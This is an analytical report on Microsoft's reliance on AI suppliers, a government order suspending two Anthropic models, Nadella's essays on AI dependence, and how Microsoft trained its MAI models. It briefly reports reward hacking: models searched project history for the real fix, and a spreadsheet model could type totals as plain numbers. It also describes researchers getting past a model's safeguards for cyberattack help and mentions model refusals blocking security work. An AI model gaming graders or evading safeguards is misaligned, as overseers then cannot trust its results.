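A week and a half after Build, a US government order showed that customers could lose Claude for reasons unrelated to price. Anthropic had launched two models on 9 June 2026. techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for general use and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the government, citing national security, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

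*US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that the order covered even foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned off both models for all customers, including Americans. Customers had very little warning. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. Eastern time that day, and set up a script to keep sending it requests, which lost access at 9:59.

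The order reportedly followed conversations between Amazon and the White House about researchers who had got Fable 5 to provide information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and cloud suppliers. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same and that security teams used them for this every day.

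The exact date access returned is unclear. On 7 July SiliconANGLE listed Fable 5's price and called the model "heavily restricted", which suggests at least some customers could buy it again within 25 days.

The effect on Microsoft's customers is also uncertain, but it was probably small. Anyone using either model through a Microsoft product would have lost it along with everyone else, but the models were only three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on them. The order did not cover older Claude models, so Copilot features that ran on those could continue. An order naming a model that Copilot Cowork had been using for months would have been far more disruptive.

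A narrower shutdown would have been hard for Microsoft to carry out, because it sells Copilot to multinational companies and an employee's work account does not normally show citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

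Microsoft needs different protection against a rise in Claude's price than against losing access to it. If Claude becomes too expensive, Microsoft can gradually move the simplest prompts to a cheaper model and keep paying for Claude where the quality justifies it. If Claude suddenly becomes unavailable, Microsoft needs a replacement it has already tested that can take over the hardest work at once. The small MAI model in Excel helps with price but does little to protect against losing Claude. For difficult tasks, Microsoft's best backup in mid-2026 was its licence to OpenAI's models, because it could run them in its own data centres even if OpenAI stopped serving them.

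Owning or licensing a model would not necessarily protect Microsoft from a government order. The Commerce Department acted because of what Fable 5 could do and who could use it. It could issue a similar order for an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts or for an MAI model. The MAI models of 2026 were unlikely targets because they were less capable than Fable 5, but Suleyman planned to catch up with the best models by 2027.

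## What has Satya Nadella warned about relying on AI suppliers?

In 2022, Nadella worried privately that Microsoft was becoming too dependent on OpenAI and that OpenAI might take its place in the industry. Since June 2026, he has publicly warned other companies that a few AI developers could absorb their expertise and take most of the profit from it. He advises companies to keep their own records of how they use AI and to make sure they can replace any model, and Microsoft sells tools for both.

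### The 2022 email about IBM

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The email became public in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyer presented it at a trial in Oakland, California, GeekWire reported. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, was suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, arguing that they had betrayed OpenAI's original nonprofit mission.

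The comparison with IBM goes back to the personal computer. According to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*, IBM built the machine in the 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft, then a small company. Microsoft also licensed its system to other manufacturers. Because buyers could run the same software on any manufacturer's machine, the manufacturers had to compete on price while Microsoft made the larger profits.

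In 2022, Microsoft supplied the data centre hardware and OpenAI made the software customers wanted. OpenAI could one day take its models to other clouds, as it became free to do in April 2026. If Microsoft earned money only by renting out computers, it would then have little to offer that its competitors lacked.

Nadella testified that Microsoft was outsourcing "a lot of the core IP development" and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He therefore wanted rights to the intellectual property that came out of the partnership, as well as cloud sales, and he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own expertise.

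The email and the testimony agree, but the email is better evidence of Nadella's thinking because he wrote it to colleagues at the time, while he testified in defense of Microsoft in a lawsuit. The Next Web goes further and describes the investment as a bet on Microsoft's survival. That may be too strong, because Microsoft also had a financial motive. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

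Despite the risk, Nadella made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI and negotiated rights to its technology as protection. Few of the companies he now advises could get such rights from an AI developer, so his public advice has had to differ from his own approach.

### The June 2026 essay and interview

On 14 June 2026 Nadella published an essay called "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", most of which appears in Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026). He worried that AI models can continuously absorb a company's expertise and turn it into something its competitors can buy.

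He divided what a company needs into "human capital", meaning the knowledge and judgement of its people, and "token capital", the AI capability that it builds and owns. The company should join the two in a "learning loop" that sits on top of whichever models it uses. Nadella named three parts of this loop:

- private evals, which are tests of whether a model is getting better at the results the company cares about;
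- private reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises on records of the company's real work and a program scores its attempts;
- a knowledge base that employees and models can search.

An insurer, for example, could save the changes its best claims handlers make to an AI's draft decisions, turn them into tests, and use those to compare or train models. If it changed suppliers, it would still have the records and the tests. Nadella said the key test of a company's control is whether it can replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise built up around it.

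He also compared AI to the first phase of globalisation, when, he wrote, outsourcing hollowed out whole industrial economies even though the GDP figures looked fine. If a few AI models captured all the value in the same way, he warned, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it".

The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* connects the essay with the US order that had cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days earlier. The order made the advice more timely, but Nadella had already described the same private tests and freedom to switch models to Stratechery at the start of June. He also said there that he first thought of models as simple services that answer one request at a time, then as something like databases, and finally decided that a company needs a "learning machine" of its own.

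A week after the essay, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Nadella, which Infinity Compliance's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella* reproduces. He said the public would not accept a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". He also said the industry could not tell people that white-collar jobs were disappearing and that AI might be a weapon, and then ask for all the electricity for its data centres. He did not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but the Journal took them to be his targets. It also gave a commercial reason for his remarks. Microsoft had no competitive frontier model, so it had joined the companies trying to turn models into interchangeable goods sold mainly on price, and was even considering hosting a version of DeepSeek.

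Nadella replied that there was room for every company to thrive. A Microsoft spokesman said the company would continue its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Nadella's proposals were not a "zero-sum game". Their view is plausible only if the market keeps growing quickly. When customers can easily replace a model, its developer has to charge less per token, though it may still earn more if customers buy many more tokens.

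### The Reverse Information Paradox

Nadella made a more specific argument on 12 July in another essay on X, "The Reverse Information Paradox". PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, describes the essay in detail.

Nadella started from a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow pointed out that information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. Suppose an engineer knows how to cut a factory's fuel use by a tenth. The factory's owner will not pay without knowing the method, but once the engineer has explained it, the owner can use it for free. This is one reason private companies invest too little in research. Patents partly solve the problem by letting inventors reveal an idea and still charge for its use.

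Nadella argued that with AI, the buyer is the one who has to reveal information. A model starts without any information about a company's customers, exceptions or standards, so employees have to supply it in their prompts. The more they supply, the more useful the answers are.

Nadella was most concerned about what he called "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools that AI agents use and, above all, the corrections people make when a model is wrong. If a bank's loan officer tells an AI that it misjudged a farmer's accounts by overlooking that farm income is seasonal, the correction contains a rule that may not be in any manual. Together, thousands of such corrections could show how the bank makes decisions, which he described as knowledge "a competitor could never buy".

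Nadella concluded that companies pay for AI with money and then must also reveal their own knowledge to make it useful. He also expected the imbalance to grow, because the supplier keeps learning about the customer while the customer learns very little about what the supplier has learned.

In Arrow's paradox, the engineer loses out as soon as the owner hears the method, because the owner cannot forget it. A language model's parameters, however, do not change when it answers a prompt, so the supplier learns something lasting only if it keeps the prompt and later studies it or trains a model on it. Whether customers give up knowledge as well as money therefore depends on what the supplier does with their data, which a contract can limit.

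Nadella's remedy was a "trust boundary" around each company's data, tests, memory and specially trained models. Nothing should cross it without the company's consent, including the exhaust. He gave his recommendations under five headings:

- **Control:** write your own evals and keep ownership of your records, feedback and decisions.
- **Capability:** build private environments in which models can learn from real work without exposing it.
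- **Choice:** make sure you could carry on with other models if you lost one.
- **Cost:** keep the software that directs the work separate from the models, so that each task can go to the most economical one.
- **Compound:** combine the other four so that the system keeps improving.

He also wanted companies to have the right to train their own models on the outputs of the models they pay for, a practice called distillation. AI developers often forbid this. Nadella found that ironic because they rely on fair use, a US copyright doctrine that allows some use of protected work without permission, to train on public data, and they reserve the right to learn from how customers use their models.

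PPC Land points out that Nadella did not announce any change to Microsoft's own products or contracts, or explain how a small company without specialist engineers could follow his advice.

### Do AI suppliers learn from business customers?

OpenAI and Anthropic have long said that they do not train their models on business customers' data by default. PPC Land cites the documentation for connecting Claude to HubSpot, which businesses use to manage sales and customer records. Anthropic does not train on data shared through the connection except in specific cases, such as when customers choose to give feedback or join a training programme. Under terms like these, the loan officer's correction should not end up in a future model if it is only part of the conversation, but it might if the officer sends it to Anthropic as feedback.

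This weakens Nadella's claim that "every correction is distilled into institutional know-how", at least if he meant the supplier's know-how. He also gave no measurement of how much suppliers gain from their customers' data. Customers still have to trust the supplier to keep its promise, because they cannot inspect its training data.

There is better evidence that companies reveal a lot to AI tools. In *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, Singh cites data from the security company Cyberhaven, which classified 34.8% of what workers submitted to AI tools as sensitive. In a survey by LayerX, another security company, 77% of employees who used AI at work had pasted company data into a chatbot. These figures do not show that AI developers trained on any of this data. The risk is greatest when employees use personal accounts, because business contracts do not cover them and users may have to opt out of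 training.

A supplier can also keep data without training on it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began storing their prompts and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if its safety software flagged them. According to Singh, this applied even where Anthropic had agreed by contract to store nothing. Microsoft blocked its own employees from using Fable 5 the next day because its internal rules require zero retention, but left the model available to GitHub Copilot and Foundry customers. Singh sees this decision as the real case behind Nadella's essay. It illustrates the choice between a more capable model and control over data, but not a supplier learning from its customers.

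Nadella's complaint about distillation has more support. Singh writes that OpenAI's standard business agreement includes a clause against distillation, and that in July both OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the US government to act on it. Microsoft is in an unusually good position because its licence already lets it use OpenAI's technology to improve its own models.

Microsoft also collects the kind of data Nadella was worried about. It logs Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts and responses, lets the customer's administrators view them, and keeps them for as long as the customer's settings require. It promises not to train foundation models on them. Anthropic makes much the same promise, so a company that does not trust one has little reason to trust the other. Singh advises buyers to ask both kinds of supplier where they store data, how long they keep it and what right the customer has to delete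 it.

Some of Nadella's advice is sound even if suppliers learn nothing from their customers. A company that throws away its employees' corrections cannot use them to test a new model or train its own.

### The CNN interview and later statements

Nadella told CNN's Fareed Zakaria that companies should keep the data around each use of a model, so that they could train their own, and should be able to continue if any one model went away. The interview was broadcast on 26 July, according to Brandsit's *Nadella (Microsoft) warns against companies becoming dependent on a single AI provider*. *Nadella warns companies relying on one AI model may not survive* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company without this control "will not remain a firm because you've essentially outsourced your thinking".

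This warning is exaggerated as a general rule. Companies already buy legal advice, accounting and software from outsiders and remain companies. The danger is more serious for a consultancy or research business, which mostly sells expertise, than for a railway that uses AI to write emails.

He made an exception for consumers, saying that in that market there has to be "some value exchange", in which people get a free service and perhaps give their data in return. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business*, calls this hypocritical. Despite his remark, the two settings in Microsoft's Copilot app for training on users' conversations were off by default, according to Windows Latest's *Satya Nadella and Copilot* (2026).

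Three days after the broadcast, on Microsoft's earnings call, Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS asked how Microsoft would benefit if customers moved to open and custom models, given how much business it does with the frontier labs. Nadella mostly repeated the case for customers. He said models should be "an input", not a means of extracting a company's knowledge. He added that companies should still use frontier models, as long as they use more than one and can swap them.

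Nadella also referred to a recent incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He said a company might need several models to repair a problem that one of them had caused, and could not risk being "subject to the refusals of one model". A security team might run into this if its only model declined to examine malicious code.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was more direct about how Microsoft benefits. She said demand for Azure was growing "no matter what model is chosen", including when customers run their own model, and Microsoft can use the same infrastructure for any of them.

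Nadella returned to the subject on the All-In podcast on 15 September, according to the Chinese-language report *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026). He asked listeners to imagine buying a database from a company that then claimed to own everything they stored in it, and losing that data if the seller withdrew their licence. He said many companies were in this position with AI. The comparison overstates the case, since storing a prompt for 30 days does not give a supplier ownership of it.

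Nadella also suggested a more useful, practical test. A company should replace the model in its AI system and rerun its own evals. If the results collapse, the company has become too dependent on that model. Almost any company with evals can try this, and the result doesn't depend on whether it believes Nadella about how suppliers use data.

### Does the advice mainly help Microsoft?

Many commentators noticed that Nadella was recommending what Microsoft sells. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, called him "a bit self-serving". The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* added that Microsoft had helped create the problem by funding OpenAI and building Copilot to access companies' emails and files. It cites a 2024 survey in which about half of data chiefs had paused or restricted Copilot because of similar fears.

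On the July earnings call, Nadella said Foundry provides agents with memory, company data, evals and "even their own self-improvement loops", nearly the same things he had told companies to keep inside their trust boundary. He also announced a new Microsoft organisation that will place 6,000 experts with customers to help them build such systems. His July essay had not named a product, but within three weeks its argument had become part of Microsoft's sales pitch.

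In *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, Ojha thinks Nadella's June essay suited Microsoft's business but was "probably right" anyway. Other executives have given similar warnings, but not all of them are independent. Nadella quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, who says customers want to own their "means of production". Nolan points out that Palantir sells software that lets companies use any model without exposing their know-how.

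Javaid Sofi, writing for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, agrees that companies should be able to switch models, but argues that this could make them more dependent on their cloud provider. A company that follows Nadella's advice on Azure would store its data there, build its agents with Microsoft's tools and connect them to Microsoft's other services. It could then replace Claude with GPT or an MAI model fairly easily, but moving to Amazon or Google could mean rebuilding much of the system and retraining the people who run it.

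Sofi attributes Microsoft's interest to an old business strategy, "commoditize your complement". A complement is something people buy along with your product, like fuel for a car, and making it cheaper leaves customers more to spend on what you sell. Microsoft did this when it licensed its operating system to every PC manufacturer, and PCs became cheap and interchangeable. AI models are now a complement to cloud computing. In 2022, Nadella had feared that OpenAI would do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM. In Sofi's analysis, Nadella's 2026 advice would help Microsoft do the same to the AI developers.

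If models became cheap and interchangeable, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025, could lose value. But Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, and Microsoft earns that money whichever models its customers prefer.

There is good evidence that switching clouds is hard. After a two-year investigation, the UK's competition regulator concluded that technical barriers, software licensing and egress fees (charges for moving data out) tie customers to their existing providers. Sofi advises companies to keep their data and evals in portable formats, limit their use of services that only one cloud offers and, where practical, keep a second provider in use. Companies cannot remove every obstacle themselves, so he also wants regulators to act. The EU's Data Act will ban egress fees from January 2027.

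Microsoft has responded to parts of this criticism. In the UK, it and Amazon agreed to take steps on egress fees and interoperability. On the July call, Nadella also announced that customers would be able to run models from the French developer Mistral in Microsoft's Sovereign Cloud, including on systems they control themselves with no outside connection. That gives customers more control over where their data is, but they would still be using Microsoft's platform. Nadella asked what happens if "any one model" goes away, and it would be just as useful for customers to ask the same about Azure.

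## How can a smaller in-house model do the work of a frontier model?

A smaller model can replace a frontier model in a product if most requests are familiar tasks and the developer trains the model intensively on them. For Excel, Microsoft gave a small coding model further training on spreadsheet work. It reported that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in user feedback on the most common tasks. Microsoft has not published results for harder spreadsheet tasks, and nearly all the evidence about MAI models comes from Microsoft.

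### MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash

The Excel model descends from two models that Microsoft announced in June 2026. The larger one, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the model has roughly 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. Its context window, the most text it can handle at once, is 256,000 tokens, or about 600 pages.

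MAI-Code-1-Flash has the same context window but only 137 billion parameters, of which it uses 5 billion for each token, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026). Its successor, released ten weeks later, is almost the same size, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), but can also read images, such as a screenshot of a web page.

| | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
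|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2 June 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
| Total parameters | About 1 trillion | 137 billion | 138 billion |
| Active parameters | 35 billion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
| Input | Text | Text | Text and images |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | Not announced at launch | $0.75 / $4.50 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

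Microsoft AI gave no prices in its launch posts. The figures for the first coding model come from modelcompare.dev's *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, which lists what GitHub Copilot customers pay. GitHub (2026) announced a 73% lower price for the successor, which is consistent with the $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens listed in modelcompare.dev's *github-copilot* (2026). A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 8 cents with GPT-5.5, 1.2 cents with the first coding model and about 0.3 cents with its successor. These are customer prices, so Microsoft's own cost of running the models can't be determined from them.

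Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a first and longest training stage in which the model processed 30 trillion tokens from web pages, public code on GitHub, books, academic papers, news and other sources. Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models at this stage and tried to remove AI-written material from what it had collected. Later it also used conversations from the consumer version of Copilot, after removing personal information and excluding people who had opted out.

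At launch, Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) described this data as "clean and appropriately licensed". By 8 June, Microsoft had changed the wording to "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade" and added an assurance that it had not distilled other companies' models. The technical report describes a mixture of "publicly available and licensed" material, and a web page can be public without its owner having licensed it for AI training. The older wording remains elsewhere, including in Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* entry in the Foundry catalogue. A business that chooses an MAI model to avoid copyright trouble would need to ask which description is right.

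### Why fewer active parameters cost less

Both models use a design called mixture of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, the "experts", and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In MAI-Thinking-1, each of these layers has 512 experts and the router picks eight. (This router works inside the model. It has nothing to do with choosing which model answers a prompt.)

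As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. MAI-Thinking-1 therefore needs about 70 billion operations per token and MAI-Code-1-Flash about 10 billion. On the same chips, the coding model could in principle process about seven times as many tokens.

The inactive parameters still take up memory, because the next token may need different experts. At one byte per parameter, MAI-Thinking-1 would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory and MAI-Code-1-Flash would need 137 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the larger model would need at least 13 chips and the smaller one at least two. This helps explain why Microsoft can run the Excel model on older chips.

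Long inputs, such as requests with thousands of spreadsheet cells, add to the cost because a model refers back to earlier tokens to write each new one. In MAI-Thinking-1, five out of every six layers refer back only 512 tokens, and the sixth covers the whole input.

The cost of a request also depends on how much the model writes. A reasoning model can produce thousands of tokens of working before a one-line answer. For most of MAI-Thinking-1's training, Microsoft AI discouraged this by subtracting a penalty from the score of each answer:

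penalty = 0.25 × (share of attempts that solve the problem) × (length of answer ÷ maximum length)

Suppose a model's answer to a problem is half the maximum length. The penalty is 0.10 if the model solves that problem 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 if it solves it 10% of the time. The model therefore learns to be brief with easy problems and to keep working on hard ones.

OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much less computation the Excel model needs. In his June interview with Stratechery, Nadella gave the example of an agent built for Land O'Lakes, an American dairy company. He said a 5-billion-parameter model had delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion.

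### How Microsoft trained the Excel model

Microsoft started with a checkpoint of MAI-Thinking-1, a copy of the model's parameters saved partway through its development. By then, Microsoft had trained the model on general text and additional material on maths, science and code, but not yet on solving problems. It compressed this checkpoint to 5 billion active parameters and turned it into a coding model. The compressed model was trained first on a small set of examples of following instructions, then on about 2 million artificial tasks that progressed from simple to complex, and finally with reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments.

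In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment contains the grader and what the model needs for the task, such as files and tools. Microsoft AI says it built coding environments for MAI-Thinking-1 by searching 102 million proposed changes to public GitHub projects for ones that fixed a documented problem and came with tests. After checking that everything ran properly, it had about 266,000 environments. In each, the model receives the project as it was before the fix and earns credit if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

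The model attempts each problem up to 128 times, and the training program compares every attempt with the average for that problem:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If 32 of the 128 attempts succeed and each success scores 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A success has an advantage of about +1.7 and a failure about −0.6. The program makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Microsoft AI discarded problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 80% of the time, because the model learns little from attempts that nearly all turn out the same way. "Hill-climbing" consists largely of repeating this process for thousands of rounds.

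For Excel, Microsoft AI continued training the finished coding model in an environment with spreadsheet tools and tasks. Microsoft AI's published diagram shows a loop in which the model chooses an action, the environment carries it out, a grader scores the output, and the program updates the model's parameters.

Microsoft has not released the tasks or the grading rules, but in a simple case the model might receive a workbook of orders and a request for total sales by region. It would read the column headings, write a formula, look at the result and correct any mistake. The grader would compare the totals with the right answer, then change one of the orders to see whether the totals update. Without that second check, the model could get full marks by typing in the totals as plain numbers. Microsoft AI had to prevent similar cheating in its coding environments, where models searched a project's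 history for the real fix.

Microsoft next tested the model on public benchmarks and on its own benchmarks. In June, it judged an MAI model tuned for Excel comparable to GPT-5.4 on these. It then put a model into the product and looked at user feedback, which is the basis for the July comparison with GPT-5.6.

It is unclear whether that feedback also went into further training. Microsoft promises not to train foundation models on Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts, so it may have used the feedback only to measure quality and decide which tasks to train the model on next.

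For this last stage in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft concentrated on command-line work and on .NET, its software development platform, because developers' feedback indicated that they cared about both. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* reports a 22% improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and 15% on .NET tasks. GitHub then scheduled the older model for removal on 10 September (*Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash*, 2026).

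### Why coding practice could help with spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is a kind of program. Its formulas refer to other cells much as one piece of code refers to another, and a single error can spread through a whole workbook. In both code and spreadsheets, an AI agent has to understand how the existing material fits together, make a change with the tools available and check the result. A model that has already learned to check its work in code may need only to learn Excel's tools and what office workers typically ask for.

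Microsoft AI found some evidence that skills carry over in this way. Including maths, science and competitive programming problems in MAI-Thinking-1's agentic training made the model better at multi-step software tasks and at using tools. But practice at multi-step tasks made no difference to its performance on single-answer maths and science problems.

Skills learned elsewhere may also not be enough without practice in the product itself. MAI-Thinking-1, which had no training designed specifically for command-line work, solved 46.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. MAI-Code-1-Flash has a seventh of MAI-Thinking-1's active parameters but solved 54.8%. Microsoft trained and tested MAI-Code-1-Flash in the harness that GitHub Copilot uses, but tested MAI-Thinking-1 in a very simple one. The two models' scores are therefore not strictly comparable,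 but they suggest that practice in the right setting can make up for a large difference in size.

Microsoft could measure how much the coding training helped in Excel by giving the same spreadsheet training to the coding model and to the general checkpoint it came from, then comparing the two. It has reported results only for the version that started from the coding model.

### Did Microsoft distil OpenAI's models?

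Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", is another way to make a small model more capable. In the simplest version, the student learns only from the teacher's answers. A developer that has the teacher's parameters can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Microsoft can obtain them from OpenAI's models because its licence includes the parameters.

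At Build, Suleyman said that MAI-Thinking-1 had reached its results with "zero distillation", according to Microsoft's transcript. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* likewise rules out distillation from third-party models. Microsoft AI says it avoids distillation because a model that imitates another remains tied to that model's design and struggles to adapt to new situations.

The claim of "zero" distillation holds only for other companies' models. Microsoft AI first trained three specialist versions of MAI-Thinking-1, one for maths and science, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then distilled these into a single model by training it on answers from all three.

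This is hard to reconcile with Nadella's statement to Stratechery, made the same week, that some performance gains come from OpenAI's IP. He said Microsoft avoids distillation during its own hill-climbing, but "at the very end" uses a method he called RKLD, with reinforcement learning on top. He expanded the abbreviation as "reverse knowledge distillation".

The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different models. Microsoft may keep MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash free of OpenAI's influence so that it can license them to customers, then distil OpenAI's models into special versions for its own products. The Excel model could be one of those versions. In its July post, Microsoft AI described only reinforcement learning for Excel but did not rule out distillation. Alternatively, Nadella could have been talking about Microsoft's modifications of OpenAI's models, or one of the two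 men may have spoken imprecisely.

Whether the Excel model learned partly from an OpenAI model affects how independent the MAI models make Microsoft. If it did, Microsoft has found a cheaper way to deliver some of OpenAI's capabilities, but it may need access to OpenAI's newer models to keep up.

In the research literature, RKLD normally refers to distillation with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student's training aims to make this quantity as small as possible:

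KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) ÷ p(y)]

Here q(y) is the probability that the student gives answer y, p(y) is the probability that the teacher gives it, and the sum covers all possible answers. The penalty is large when the student often gives an answer that the teacher rarely gives. The forward version, KL(p ‖ q), swaps the two models, so its penalty is large when the student rarely gives an answer that the teacher often gives.

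Suppose someone asks for sales by region. The teacher usually builds a pivot table (Excel's tool for summarising data), often writes formulas instead, and very rarely gets the totals wrong. The table compares two possible students, and a lower divergence is better.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pivot table | 60% | 98% | 45% |
| Correct formulas | 39% | 1% | 30% |
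| Wrong totals | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| Reverse KL | | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Forward KL | | 1.13 | 0.24 |

Reverse KL favours Student A, which has mastered one of the teacher's two methods and almost never makes a mistake, while forward KL favours Student B, which has learned both but is wrong a quarter of the time. Reverse KL suits this purpose better because a small model may not have the capacity to learn everything the teacher can do, and an Excel user needs only one correct answer.

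MAI-Thinking-1 splits text into tokens using a vocabulary from OpenAI. This would make distillation from a teacher with the same vocabulary easier, because a developer can compare the two models' probabilities token by token. Microsoft AI had seen some improvement with its own vocabularies, but said it chose OpenAI's because it works with existing in-house tools. The choice is not evidence of distillation. Microsoft has not published the procedure Nadella described, so the teacher, the student and the exact objective are unknown.

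### The comparisons at Build

Suleyman said at Build that human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. The data company Surge AI managed the raters, who judged answers to 1,276 English prompts. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of the comparisons, lost 45% and tied the rest. Against Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's larger model, it won 43% and lost 52%.

The narrow lead over Sonnet came from style and from more concise, relevant answers. The raters found no clear difference in accuracy, completeness or how well the models followed instructions. The test has little bearing on Excel because Microsoft AI had removed Copilot prompts that needed outside tools, and the three largest groups of prompts, about 40% of the total, were general questions, requests for ideas or advice, and writing tasks.

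Suleyman's main coding claim was that MAI-Thinking-1 stood "right alongside" Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests how well models make changes to real software projects. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% and Opus scored 53.4%. Microsoft AI's technical report shows Opus further ahead on two other coding tests, by 80.8% to 73.5% on SWE-Bench Verified and by 65.4% to 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Microsoft AI took Opus's scores from Anthropic's publications, so differences in the test set-up may account for part of each gap.

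Microsoft ran or commissioned all of these tests. Nobody had published an independent evaluation of MAI-Thinking-1 when the AI newsletter The Batch covered it in *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, and independent results were still hard to find in early December 2026.

### Results in GitHub Copilot

At launch, Microsoft AI compared MAI-Code-1-Flash only with Claude Haiku 4.5. It reported that the MAI model solved more tasks on all four coding benchmarks and could solve "harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens". The 60% figure came from SWE-Bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro, where both models solved fewer tasks, the MAI model used only 6% fewer tokens.

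In August Microsoft published new tests that also included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. All the models ran in GitHub Copilot's own harness.

| | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, tasks solved | 71.6% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| Average tokens per task | 10,800 | 20,900 | 9,400 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks solved | 51.7% | 49.4% | 60.7% |
| Average tokens per task | 14,200 | 25,500 | 21,900 |

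Microsoft's lead over Haiku on SWE-Bench Verified had shrunk from 5.0 percentage points to 1.8 because Haiku scored higher in the new tests. GPT-5.4 Mini was clearly ahead on command-line tasks, though it used more tokens on them. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash then overtook it on those tasks, scoring 62.9%.

SWE-Bench scores may also overstate how well the MAI model would handle unfamiliar work. Microsoft lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the datasets from the later stages of training. These may not contain the test questions, but they would have given the model practice at the same type of problem.

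The results from real use, which Microsoft AI published in July, avoid that problem. In VS Code, programmers accepted code from MAI-Code-1-Flash about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Haiku 4.5, and its median token use was 10% lower than either model's. Its users were 6% more likely to come back on several days than GPT-5.4 Mini users, and 11% more likely than Haiku users.

Microsoft AI did not give the number of users or explain how it decided who got which model. At launch, some people chose MAI-Code-1-Flash from a menu, while Copilot's automatic setting assigned it to others. If the automatic setting gave MAI-Code-1-Flash easier requests, programmers would have accepted more of its code even if it were no better than the other models. Random assignment would rule out this explanation, but Microsoft AI did not report using it.

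Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality too, since a programmer can accept code and later delete it. For the August model, Microsoft AI added a better measure, "code survival", which presumably tracks how much of the code programmers keep. It was 4% higher than with the first version.

None of these real-world comparisons includes a large model. GitHub (2026) placed MAI-Code-1-Flash in its small tier and recommended it for "lightweight coding workflows".

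### Results in Excel

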